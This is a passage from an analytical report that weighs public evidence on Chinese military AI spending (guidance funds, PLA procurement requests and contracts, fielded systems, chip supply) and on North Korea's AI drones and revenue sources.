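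2. The sponsor puts in some budget money, usually 20% to 30% of the target, and asks other investors for the rest. Officials call the other investors' money "social capital".
3. A fund manager chooses investments, often with officials on the committee or holding a veto.
4. The fund buys stakes in companies, or puts its money into smaller funds that do so.
5. The companies spend the money on whatever their business needs.

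Guangzhou used this model in April 2026 for a 20 billion yuan AI fund. The city plans to use its own "small investment" to attract "large capital" from the private sector, according to *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (Song, 2026).

The announced sum is the target in step 1, and much of it never reaches step 5. By early 2020 China's 1,741 guidance funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion. In 2018 China's National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture capital guidance funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. Funds that do invest may take up to ten years to spend their capital.

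Much "social capital" comes from state-owned companies and state banks, although the term suggests private money. In four provincial funds that Shandong's government reviewed in 2018, direct government money and provincial state-owned firms supplied 80.5% of the capital. Counting only the sponsor's contribution therefore misses some state money, while counting the full fundraising target includes money that nobody has supplied.

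The same yuan can also appear in two totals when one fund invests in another. The national AI fund of 60 billion yuan that China set up in 2025 got its money from the "Big Fund", the state's chip investment fund, according to *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025). ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* lists the Big Fund's three rounds as 138.7 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan, or about 687 billion in total. Adding the AI fund's 60 billion to that total would count money twice.

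The money also doesn't always go to new technology. In a 2018 press tally, nearly three-quarters of guidance fund investments went to companies that were already expanding or mature. The manager of one county fund in Zhejiang used 90.8 million yuan to buy shares in companies on an over-the-counter market. Still, Luong and colleagues found that the better-run funds were raising and investing large sums, and they think guidance funds very likely work better than the cash handouts China might otherwise use.

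### Tianjin's $15 billion

In May 2018 the port city of Tianjin announced funds worth 100 billion yuan (then $15.7 billion) for the AI industry. Commentators compared the sum, usually given as $15 billion, with what the US government spent on AI research. Colvin and colleagues found that, unlike the US figure, Tianjin's did not appear to be annual, to come from the central government, to be for research or to be money actually spent.

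The city hoped to raise most of the money from financial institutions in China and abroad, private companies and other investors, according to Chayora's *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*. Neither Chayora's account nor China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds* gives an amount already raised, so the calculation below uses the shares of their targets that other funds had raised. The middle column uses one-third, the most that Acharya and Arnold thought China's guidance funds as a whole had raised by late 2018. The right-hand column uses one-tenth, the share that a Shanghai AI fund with the same target had when it started in August 2019.

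| Step | If Tianjin raised a third | If Tianjin raised a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | $15.7 billion | $15.7 billion |
| Raised | $5.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Invested per year, over ten years | $520 million | $160 million |
| City's own share, at 20% to 30% | $100 million to $160 million | $30 million to $50 million |

On these assumptions, the city's own spending would be at most about a hundredth of the headline figure each year. The real amount could be higher, because Shanghai's tenth was only a start and state-owned investors may have supplied much of Tianjin's "social capital". *Shanghai launches AI investment fund* (He, 2019) reports plans to reach the full 100 billion yuan. If all of Tianjin's social capital was state money, the third row is the better measure.

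Very little in the announcement points to the military. The money was for "emerging industries" such as intelligent robots, hardware and software, with 30 billion yuan reserved for smart devices and for upgrading traditional industry. Colvin and colleagues doubted that the fund was mainly for AI at all. The separate 10 billion yuan fund that Tianjin announced at the same time is a better place to look for military spending. The vice-mayor listed "military-civilian integration" as one of the five fields it would support, alongside robotics, chips, information services and the industrial internet.

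A search for Tianjin's 100 billion yuan AI fund can also turn up a different fund. *Tianjin government launches $14.5b guidance fund* (Burroughs, 2017) reports that in April 2017 the city was seeking the same amount, starting with 20 billion yuan, for a fund covering advanced manufacturing, information technology and aerospace.

### The $184 billion estimate

The $184 billion is much better than any announced target because it comes from records of actual investments. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, assembled data on 1,863 Chinese government funds from two investment databases and the national company register. They then traced the money through as many as four layers of intermediate funds, which let them link more than 90% of it to companies that make or sell something. Without the tracing they would have missed most of the money, because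 the funds sent 73% of it through other funds.

The study summarized in Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* identified AI companies by searching the business descriptions of 80 million registered firms for 13 terms. About 1.4 million firms matched. Government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 of them between 2000 and 2023, in more than 20,000 transactions, for an average of $19 million per company. The summary mistakenly spreads the money over all 1.4 million firms, which would give each one about $130,000.

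The search terms include "machine learning" and "computer vision", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". A firm's business description lists what it may do, which can be much broader than what it does, so a maker of conveyor belts could be counted. This probably explains part of the gap between the $184 billion and earlier estimates. For 2018, Acharya and Arnold estimated that guidance funds invested $2 billion to $8 billion in AI-related business, and suspected the true figure was lower. Colvin and colleagues put the maximum at $6 billion, the total venture capital that Chinese AI companies received that year. The $184 billion averages $7.7 billion a year over the whole period, including the early 2000s. Beraja and colleagues found that the investment grew steadily from 2015, so the later years must be well above that average.

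The earlier estimates could also be too low. Colvin and colleagues took their maximum from commercial databases of venture deals, which may miss state money that passes through several funds. Both explanations could be true, and the published totals don't show how much each contributes.

The $184 billion isn't a military figure, because the data don't show who the companies' customers are. The funds' choices don't suggest a mainly military purpose either. AI companies received 23% of government funds' money and 21% of private funds' money, so government funds favored AI only slightly more than private investors did. Government funds were also relatively more common in poorer provinces, which fits their job of developing local economies. Neither pattern rules out military aims for particular investments.

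Accounting is another reason not to add the $184 billion to military spending. The money buys shares that the state can later sell, while a defence ministry gets no money back when it pays for software. If a company the state invested in then sells its product to the PLA, the price presumably recovers some of the development cost, so counting both the investment and the contract would count part of that cost twice.

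Stanford HAI cites the $184 billion more narrowly, to warn that private investment figures understate China's total spending on AI. That use is sound as long as readers notice that the $184 billion covers 24 years, while the American figure beside it covers one. The estimate also stops in 2023, so a current total would be higher. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) found that government venture investment had been growing rapidly since 2014 and leaned more towards manufacturing than private investment did.

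### Civilian suppliers that do sell to the PLA

The best public evidence of actual transfer to the military is the list of companies that won the PLA's AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. McFaul and colleagues looked up the 338 organisations that won at least two and sorted them into three groups. They call a company that reports no state ownership a "nontraditional vendor". The table's count of state-owned companies' contracts is calculated from their total and average values, and the averages cover only contracts with a known price.

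| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Known value | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. They are mostly young and small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, and more than 200 have less than $10 million in registered capital (the sum shareholders have committed to invest).

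Eleven of the 15 organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned firms or research institutions tied to the defence sector. The electronics group CETC won 90, the most of any state-owned firm. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence for their close work with the PLA, won 33. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

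McFaul and colleagues also found that all three groups won a little over 60% of the contracts they bid for, and suggest that state firms face more competition than people assume. The win rates are weak evidence for this, because every bidder in the sample had won at least twice and each notice lists only the three best bids.

The ownership data is also weak, because McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies say on their own websites. They consider it almost certain that many of the vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Until 2021, iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build Chinese surveillance systems. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate owners after the sale. iFlytek Digital's contracts include a speech-processing and translation system and a decision-support system.

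Some vendors advertise their military work. One Beijing company promotes combat simulations that it says several PLA branches use for training and war games, and a company in Xi'an says it makes military drones that can swarm. Others have large civilian businesses. The drone maker JOUAV, which won 12 contracts, says it has sold to clients in 40 countries. PIESAT, a satellite-data company, won a $573,000 contract for a big-data and AI system.

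Sichuan Tengden is the clearest case of civilian state money helping to fund a weapon. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi soon made large investments in it. It later sold the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Part of those provincial investments arguably belongs in a total for military investment, since the state helped pay to develop a combat drone outside the defence budget. The label "nontraditional vendor" is loose, since it covers Tengden even though two provincial governments were among its early investors.

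Civilian funding for universities may also serve the military. Tsinghua won seven PLA contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for testing drones against AI. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank's tracker rates as "low risk" for defence ties, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. The PLA paid for these projects, but civilian budgets presumably paid for most of the laboratories and salaries behind them.

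An analyst could narrow the $184 billion by matching names. The 243 vendors are registered companies, and the Chinese register that Beraja and colleagues used lists shareholders, so it should be possible to find which vendors government funds have invested in. Even if they had invested in all 243, at the average of $19 million each, the total would be $4.6 billion, or 2.5% of the $184 billion. The true total could be higher, because this estimate leaves out companies with a single contract or only secret ones, and a company like Tengden may well have received far more than the average. The estimate also overstates the military share for any vendor that sells mostly to civilians. Correcting for that would require each company's military revenue. An analyst could start with JOUAV and PIESAT, which are listed in Shanghai and have to publish accounts.

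## What China's military is asking for, testing and fielding

For many Chinese military AI programmes, outsiders can find no supplier or price. They can still judge a programme's progress by what the PLA writes, asks for, displays and uses. This doesn't give a spending figure, but it helps to show whether an estimate is plausible, because an army that has equipped dozens of units with AI has spent far more than one that has only published articles about it.

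The kinds of evidence run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctrine | Leaders want a capability | Whether anyone is building it |
| Requests | A unit has a need and probably some money | Whether any supplier can meet it |
| Awards | A buyer has promised to pay a supplier | Whether the product works |
| Tests | The system worked at least once, in conditions the testers chose | Whether it works against an enemy |
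| Parades | The equipment exists, or a convincing mock-up does | What the software can do |
| Exercises | Ordinary units have the equipment | How much of the work people still do |
| Deployment | A unit has the system for real operations | How often the unit uses it, and how well it works |

A parade ranks above a test as evidence because the equipment shown usually has to exist in several copies. That matters for vehicles but hardly at all for software, which spectators can't see. For an algorithm, a documented test is much better evidence than a parade.

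Secrecy also distorts what outsiders can learn about the PLA's use of AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. It found that Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much depth as AI in military logistics. A warehouse system may look more advanced than a targeting system only because the PLA has less reason to hide it.

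News reports often treat weak evidence as if it were stronger. In November 2026, two US House committees reported on the PLA's use of Chinese commercial models. ChinaTechNews's rewrite of an agency story, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), describes the military as "actively using" DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. But the procurement records it describes are only requests for servers able to run those models. The committees also found that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another AI developer, most recently in August. The story doesn't report what they discussed.

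Doctrine is the weakest evidence because it takes little effort to write. In 2021 PLA writers began to describe "multi-domain precision warfare" as the force's core operational concept, according to the Department of War. The concept is to link sensors and commanders in one network, use AI to process the data quickly, and strike weak points in the US military's systems. PLA Daily, the force's official newspaper, printed one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. These articles are good evidence of what leaders want officers to think about. The department judges that the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare in 2024.

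### What PLA units asked for in 2023 and 2024

CSET's February 2026 study of more than 9,000 requests for proposals (RFPs) is the main public source on what China's military is asking for. Probasco and colleagues selected the RFPs, all from 2023 and 2024, using the same method and broad definition of AI as CSET's study of award notices. A language model translated them into English, and the researchers then read a large part of the collection, referring back to the Chinese text.

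They set aside most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites for later papers. What remained fell mostly into four areas:

- **Decision support.** Units wanted software that forecasts unrest, political tension or natural disasters from news, social media and business data. Others wanted help with allocating forces or coordinating many drones.
- **Sensing at sea and in space.** Requests covered tracking ships, recognising submarines, combining signals from different sensors and following satellites. Some were for ocean mapping and weather forecasting, which civilian agencies also need.
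- **Surveillance.** Much of this was base security, such as face recognition at the gates. One request listed more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Units also wanted to check phones and online accounts, partly for signs of gambling, which may mean that the PLA was looking for soldiers whom someone could blackmail or bribe.
- **Information campaigns.** Units asked for tools to make and to detect faked video, and to analyse how opinions spread online.

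The small budgets and short deadlines look like experimentation, and Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA had low expectations for each project. But a unit buying a nearly finished product would also set a deadline of three to six months. Many RFPs required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which seems odd if the PLA was looking for new ideas.

The absence of major weapons from the published requests is weak evidence that the PLA has no large AI weapons programmes. The PLA probably publishes such detailed requests to reach companies outside the arms industry, whereas a navy does not need a public notice to find a shipyard that can build a destroyer. The collection would therefore lean towards software and small equipment even if most of the money went elsewhere.

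CSET found 9,000 requests for proposals (RFPs) and 2,857 award notices, or about three requests for every award. One purchase can produce several requests, because CSET counts notices of intent, price inquiries and calls for bids all as RFPs. Requests from late 2024 may also have led to awards in 2025, outside the sample. The totals therefore don't show what share of requests ended in a contract, but CSET could find out by matching its two collections project by project.

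The awards support the idea of widespread trials. CSET identified 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI contract in those two years, and only 338 won a second. The other 1,222 may have sold the PLA something it tried once, although some will have won other contracts that the PLA didn't publish.

The RFP study has limits as a basis for estimates. It covers no classified documents. It also gives no counts by technique or military task, because many requests mix several or are too vague to categorize. Probasco and colleagues write that a "notable number" of the requests for intelligence and surveillance concerned the sea, but they don't give the number. They also included doubtful cases, such as some space requests in which "algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbital calculations.

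Outsiders can't repeat CSET's analysis because the source documents are now offline. Applying its published keyword list to newer requests could show whether similar themes appear, but would not check the original findings. Probasco and colleagues leave it to other researchers to measure how much the PLA has adopted of what it requested.

### What outsiders have seen

The Pentagon's annual report on China, published in December 2025, is the most authoritative public account of the PLA's AI work. It says that in 2024 China's defence industry was "researching, developing, and delivering" AI capabilities to the PLA. Its examples come mostly from what the industry advertised, much of it at the Zhuhai Airshow in November 2024. Exhibits included a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter meant to control accompanying drones, and drone launchers mounted on trucks and aircraft.

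The department called the AI features advertised for these products either "aspirational" or "modest". People generally still had to set fixed targets in advance, fly the systems remotely or give them a lot of other input.

The evidence of actual use is better for hacking. By 2024, Chinese state-affiliated groups had used AI to gather information on networks, support social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and refine the commands they ran. "State-affiliated" can include contractors and civilian intelligence services, so some of this may not be the PLA's work.

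The report also lists areas in which China kept investing in military AI, including drones, intelligence analysis and information campaigns, but it doesn't say how much China spent on them. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* repeats the list. The Pentagon's analysts may well have secret evidence for every item, but readers have to take that on trust.

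The Chinese government promoted the September 2025 parade as a display of intelligentization. Two weeks beforehand, the defence ministry, Xinhua and People's Daily all ran headlines about the "high degree of intelligentization" of the forces taking part. The People's Daily article gave three examples, of which only the first is a weapon: unmanned combat systems, simulations for rehearsing the parade, and AI for registering and monitoring equipment.

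The clearest report from 2026 of AI on a system in service concerns the Qinzhou, a guided-missile frigate. The navy is adding an algorithm to help the ship cover blind spots in air defence, according to Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). An official military website announced this on 30 March, citing state media. The claim comes only from Chinese sources, and outsiders cannot tell how well the algorithm performs. Analysts told Military Times that China was choosing its AI projects carefully and did not expect to match the United States soon.

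In early August, China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), which drew on the South China Morning Post. The unveiling doesn't show that air force units use the system.

Footage of exercises is plentiful. In January, Chinese state television showed a navy unit using attack drones to simulate low-altitude strikes, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #14* (2026). In August, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed soldiers training with robot dogs and drones. Such footage is fair evidence that the units have the equipment, but not that it operates autonomously, since a soldier may be steering a robot dog with a handheld controller.

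The most detailed test results come from a weak source, the Libyan news site Ean Libya. It reported that China's National University of Defense Technology had built a "digital chief of staff" for battalions, which combines language models with live maps. In a simulated amphibious landing, the system reportedly reached decisions 43% faster than human officers and stayed more than 90% accurate under heavy jamming. Only five officers took part, and the article gives no accuracy figure for them, so the test doesn't show whether the system's decisions were better. Its developers say that battalions are already adopting it.

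### Swarms, submarines and warehouses

Putting the evidence for one kind of system together is more informative than looking at any single announcement.

Drone swarms have reached the test stage. PLA officers have written about overwhelming an enemy's defences with large groups of cheap drones, and PLA researchers have published many papers on formation control and on dividing tasks among drones. In January 2026, state television reported that university researchers had tested their algorithms on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200. Wang and colleagues mention the broadcast but still regard swarms as under development. Light-show companies also fly hundreds of drones at once, but they follow a script. Dividing up the work without a script while an enemy is jamming the drones is harder, and the broadcast is little evidence that the tested drones can do it.

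Public evidence suggests that submarine detection is at an earlier stage. PLA units have requested a lot of software for finding submarines, but PLA researchers complain of limited underwater sensors and a lack of environmental data. The 2025 parade included underwater drones, but their appearance doesn't show how well they can detect submarines. There is strong public evidence that the PLA wants this capability and almost no evidence that it has it, though a navy would keep a working system secret.

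Warehouse management is the PLA's best-documented use of AI, with reports from army, navy and air force units in the provinces. Wang and colleagues found such reports from several regions, along with many articles on AI in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications up to July 2025 of using AI for faster targeting decisions and cooperation between unmanned systems, with no concrete applications or results. If the public record is representative, which it may not be, the PLA uses AI mostly in offices, classrooms and warehouses.

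Analysts can use this kind of reading to estimate spending. They can count the units that have a system and multiply by the price of a similar commercial product to get a rough figure for the hardware. The software is harder to price, for the same reasons that apply to a drone with a tracking aid.

The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, argues in *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the PLA may be preparing for an advanced kind of unmanned warfare that is poorly suited to current wars of attrition, which favor large numbers of cheap weapons. The institute concedes that the PLA's approach may prove better over time.

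### What PLA authors complain about

Chinese military writers are often more critical of the PLA's AI than foreign commentators are. CSET's 2024 review, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, covered 59 Chinese journal articles by officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of the writers worried that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. The articles date from 2020 to 2022, so they are poor evidence of how Chinese experts see the gap now.

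Similar worries appear in newer writing. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 articles in PLA Daily, whose writers expected large advantages from AI but also warned of malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. In the articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the most basic complaint was a shortage of real-world data, for example from complex air combat. Their writers proposed collecting more data, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need less. They also worried about AI that invents facts, hidden backdoors, and commanders who stop looking beyond what the system shows them.

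Another common complaint is about people. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to:

- judge a situation
- understand their superiors' intentions
- make decisions
- deploy forces
- handle surprises

The PLA wants decision-support software partly because it distrusts these officers. But an author at the Nanjing Army Command College argues that good results depend on users asking the right questions and understanding what AI can't do. If so, the software will be least useful to units whose officers lack those skills, which are also the units that need it most.

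There is reason to discount these complaints somewhat. A researcher who works on artificial data has a reason to write that real data is scarce, and journal articles may not reflect what units actually do. But Wang and colleagues point out that Chinese news media may leave out weaknesses that embarrass the Communist Party. A problem that appears in several technical journals and in the army's own newspaper is probably real.

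### Purges

On 7 May 2026, Xinhua reported that a military court had sentenced two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, to death with reprieve for corruption, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #21* (2026). Li had earlier headed the department that buys the PLA's equipment. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) describes removals in the defence industry and in military research organisations, particularly the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Erickson (2025) noted in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon's report listed widespread removals of generals and admirals, including some not previously reported publicly.

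None of these accounts connects a removal to a particular AI project, so any effect on AI has to be inferred. Corruption diverts money, and investigations can also slow honest work. In July 2024, the party leadership called for more military-civil fusion and, in the same resolution, for tougher investigations of collusion between the public and private sectors. Given both demands, a procurement officer might well decide that it is safest to buy from a state-owned company, or not to buy at all.

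### Chips

The Department of War judged that limited access to high-performance AI chips was still holding back China's AI sector in 2024. It said Chinese companies were coping through measures such as more efficient software, stockpiles and shell companies. DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia processors of various types, and Huawei had used shell companies to get about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

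WireScreen, a company that studies Chinese business records, found failed tenders, supplier shortages and attempts to disguise purchases in PLA procurement records. It also found that the PLA kept getting restricted American hardware through intermediaries after each new round of export controls. The Nvidia A100, which the US barred from export to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, more than any other model. This figure counts documents rather than chips, and a unit whose tender failed received nothing from it.

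Nvidia has responded to such findings by saying that the quantities are tiny. Its spokesperson John Rizzo said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. This is a good argument that PLA units aren't training leading models themselves, but the chips can still be useful to them because a unit can run a finished model on a single server.

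The PLA can therefore do a lot with few chips as long as Chinese companies keep releasing good models. The companies need far more hardware than any military laboratory, and if they ran short, the PLA's software would suffer too, even if no military tender failed. Their supply may have improved since the Pentagon made its assessment. In late 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to obtain export licences for the H200, a more powerful processor than the A100.

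## North Korea

No credible public figure exists for North Korea's military AI spending. The government announces its defence budget only as a share of state spending. According to Grevatt and MacDonald (2024) of the defence publisher Janes, that share was 15.9% for 2024, the same as in recent years, and the state news agency KCNA gave no monetary figure. Janes put the whole defence budget for 2023 at about $1.47 billion, which is less than CSET's estimate of what the Chinese military spends on AI alone.

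The methods that analysts use on China all need documents that North Korea doesn't publish. The residual method needs a science budget itemised enough to leave a meaningful remainder, the contract-count method needs award notices, and tracing state investment needs a company register that lists shareholders. For North Korea, outsiders may have to rely on an advertisement. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), Hyuk Kim's study for the specialist website 38 North, describes a flyer in which the Yalu River Technology Development Company promotes security cameras that use neural networks and claims to have partners in more than 20 countries. The flyer isn't evidence of who owns the firm or whether the army is a customer.

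### What state media has shown

In November 2024 Kim Jong Un ordered mass production of suicide attack drones, which fly into a target and explode. In March 2025 he oversaw tests of suicide drones that the state news agency KCNA said used AI, and of reconnaissance drones that it said could track targets on land and at sea. *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones* (Sobhan, 2025) reports that KCNA quoted him as saying "unmanned equipment and artificial intelligence should be top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces.

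On 18 September 2025 Kim watched a test of attack drones called Kumsong, a name state media had not used before. He ordered officials to develop the "newly-introduced" AI technology quickly and to expand "serial production capacity", according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korea's Kim oversees performance test of tactical attack drones*. The production orders are the most useful of these statements for estimating spending, because factories and parts cost money, but the reports of them give no quantities.

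North Korea's claims about military AI widened in 2026. In February Kim said that new rocket launchers incorporated "AI technology", according to The Star's *North Korea's Kim Jong Un says new military goals to be set* (2026). Later that month, at the Ninth Party Congress, which sets five-year goals, he announced plans for drones, AI attack systems and weapons that can hit satellites, Malay Mail (2026) reported. In September he toured munitions factories and called for wider use of AI in offensive and defensive weapons, according to the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

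In his most recent statement, at an exhibition of unmanned aircraft on 29 October 2026, Kim called for "absolute superiority" in drone technology and again described high-level AI in unmanned weapons as a top priority, according to bdnews24's *Kim Jong Un urges drone dominance as North Korea fires missiles, rockets* (2026). By then he had been calling it a top priority for a year and a half. This is good evidence of lasting interest, but an analyst can't infer a budget from it, because Kim has several top priorities. At the February congress he also promised more nuclear weapons and more ways to deliver them.

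### What the footage can prove

KCNA's photographs of the October event show drones with the air force's emblem and what looks like a drone crashing into a military vehicle on a hill and exploding. Analysts can use such pictures to establish that the aircraft exists, flies and carries a working warhead. Its shape also gives clues to its origin. The drones in the September 2025 test resembled Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harop, according to The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*.

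The pictures can't show who or what chose the target. A drone strike on a parked mock-up looks the same from the ground whether a pilot steered the drone over a video link, someone entered the coordinates beforehand, or the drone's software recognised the vehicle.

Experts drew different conclusions from the same 2025 drone test. Yu Yong-weon, a South Korean lawmaker on the defence committee, thought the drones probably had "rudimentary AI" that learns the shapes of targets. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification thought they had been upgraded to allow fully autonomous strikes. The most cautious reading, and the one that best fits the footage, came from Bruce Bennett of RAND, who said it was unclear how much people were controlling the drones and that a mixture of human and AI control was quite possible.

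Some of the small drones at the October 2026 show appeared to be guided by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't interrupt, according to Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian*. Such a cable normally carries video to a pilot and commands to the drone, so it suggests that a person was flying. A drone that hit a moving vehicle after losing its link would be much better evidence of autonomy, but viewers would have to rely on KCNA's claim that the link was lost.

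La Nouvelle Tribune's *Corée du Nord : l'armée s'entraîne à frapper des chars américains* (2026) reports that North Korea also claims its drones are 100% accurate. A success rate means little without the number of attempts. A drone that hits its target 75% of the time will still hit ten out of ten in about one series in eighteen, and state media chooses which series to broadcast.

North Korea appears to exaggerate how ready its other weapons are. In December 2026, South Korea's Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that the North's new cluster warheads were less advanced than Pyongyang claimed, its hypersonic glide vehicles were still in development, and its two new destroyers were not fully operational (The Korea Times, *N. Korea appears to be nearing exterior completion of nuclear-powered sub*, 2026). The article reports nothing from the agency on AI. These weapons were real but less ready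 than their unveiling suggested, and the same is probably true of the AI drones.

### Papers, briefings and satellite images

North Korean scientists publish some of their work, and one paper concerns war directly. In 2022 the journal *Information Science* carried a study of a war game that uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error by collecting rewards. According to 38 North's 2024 study, the researchers rewarded the software for three things:

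- winning the battle
- the number of shells that hit the enemy, relative to the number fired
- how long it survived, relative to the length of the battle

The researchers didn't explain the simulated battlefield or the software agent, but Hyuk Kim infers that they had small artillery battles in mind. Kim describes such work as embryonic. The researchers cited a study of air combat whose lead Chinese author has ties to the PLA's research institutions. A database lists a Ri Jong Hyok of Kim Il Sung University who published with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020. This may be the paper's lead author, but the match rests mainly on the shared name and field.

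This paper shows that a few scientists understand a common technique and want to apply it to combat. It is weak evidence of spending, because a simulation this simple can run on ordinary computers. Hyuk Kim considers any assessment of North Korea's current AI capability "extremely speculative".

38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes military uses such as autonomous systems and suicide drones as experiments, some still at an early stage. It also describes how North Korea acquires AI expertise in a way that would never appear in a defence budget. North Korean IT workers use false identities to get remote jobs abroad, and some seek out companies that develop AI. One used a language model to answer questions during an interview with an AI organisation, and about 20 other companies showed interest in hiring the worker for AI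 roles the same day. The foreign employer pays for the training, and some workers have their government's permission to steal the employer's technology.

Military intelligence may acquire those skills. Reports suggest the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main spy agency, is setting up AI units such as Research Center 227 near the universities that train its hackers.

South Korean intelligence is the other main source. In 2024 officials said that North Korea was using generative AI to look for hacking targets, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. On 29 October 2026 the National Intelligence Service (NIS) told lawmakers that the North had created an organisation to oversee defence AI development (Song 2026, *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*). If this is correct, several institutions were probably already working on military AI, since otherwise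 there would be little to oversee.

These briefings are hard to check because the public hears of them from a lawmaker who has spoken to the agency, and the agency keeps its evidence secret. Officials may also have reasons to stress the threat. In November 2026 South Korea's defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, told the National Assembly's budget committee that the North was closing the gap in science and technology, though the South still had the upper hand in conventional forces (Park, 2026, *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*).

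Satellite images can't show a drone's software, but an analyst could use the floor area of an assembly hall to roughly estimate the maximum number of drones it could produce. Images are more useful for ships. DW's *North Korea spends war windfall on arms, infrastructure* (2026) reports that they show North Korea enlarging its ports at Nampo and Chongjin for a new generation of warships.

### Sanctions monitoring after the UN panel

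Until 2024 a UN panel of experts reported twice a year on how countries were breaking the sanctions on North Korea. Russia vetoed its renewal, and the panel's mandate expired on 30 April 2024. That October, 11 countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do similar work, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

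The team has since reported on arms transfers, on hacking and IT workers, and on labourers abroad. Its evidence comes from member governments and open sources. In *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (MSMT, 2026), the team says it can't independently verify everything in the media reports it cites, but has high confidence in its conclusions. It gave 35 countries notice and a chance to respond before publishing.

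The UN panel that used to monitor North Korea had members from Russia and China, who could object to a draft. The team that replaced it has none, so it can probably report more freely on those two countries, but its members also challenge its reports less. None of the team's three subjects is AI spending, and its work is most useful for estimating North Korea's income.

### Where the money comes from

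North Korea's military can draw on much more than the announced budget.

| Source | Estimate | Period | Who estimated it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence budget | $1.47 billion | 2023 | Janes |
| Support for Russia's war | $7.7 billion to $14 billion | about three years to May 2026 | South Korea's NIS |
| Workers abroad | $450 million to $800 million | 2025 | MSMT |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | more than $2 billion | 2025 | US State Department |
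| Stolen cryptocurrency | $7.4 billion | 2026, to 30 October | TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency |

Adding the rows would be a mistake because the defence budget is spending, which the government may partly fund with money from the other rows. The NIS figure might also include some of the wages North Korean workers earn in Russia.

Russia is paying North Korea for ammunition and soldiers. North Korea shipped up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds, according to MSMT findings that Reuters reported in 2025. It has also sent more than 16,000 troops since October 2024. South Korea's Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that at least 2,000 of them have died. North Korea in effect confirmed this in April 2026, when Kim opened a memorial with more than 2,200 names, ISDP (2026) reports.

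The NIS estimate averages $2.6 billion to $4.7 billion a year over three years, roughly two to three times Janes' figure for the defence budget. The estimate covers "economic value" as well as financial aid, so part may have arrived as goods. DW lists provincial factories, hospitals, housing, warships, roads and bridges among the uses of this income, but doesn't mention AI. Marcus Noland of the Peterson Institute for International Economics warns that peace in Ukraine could end the income.

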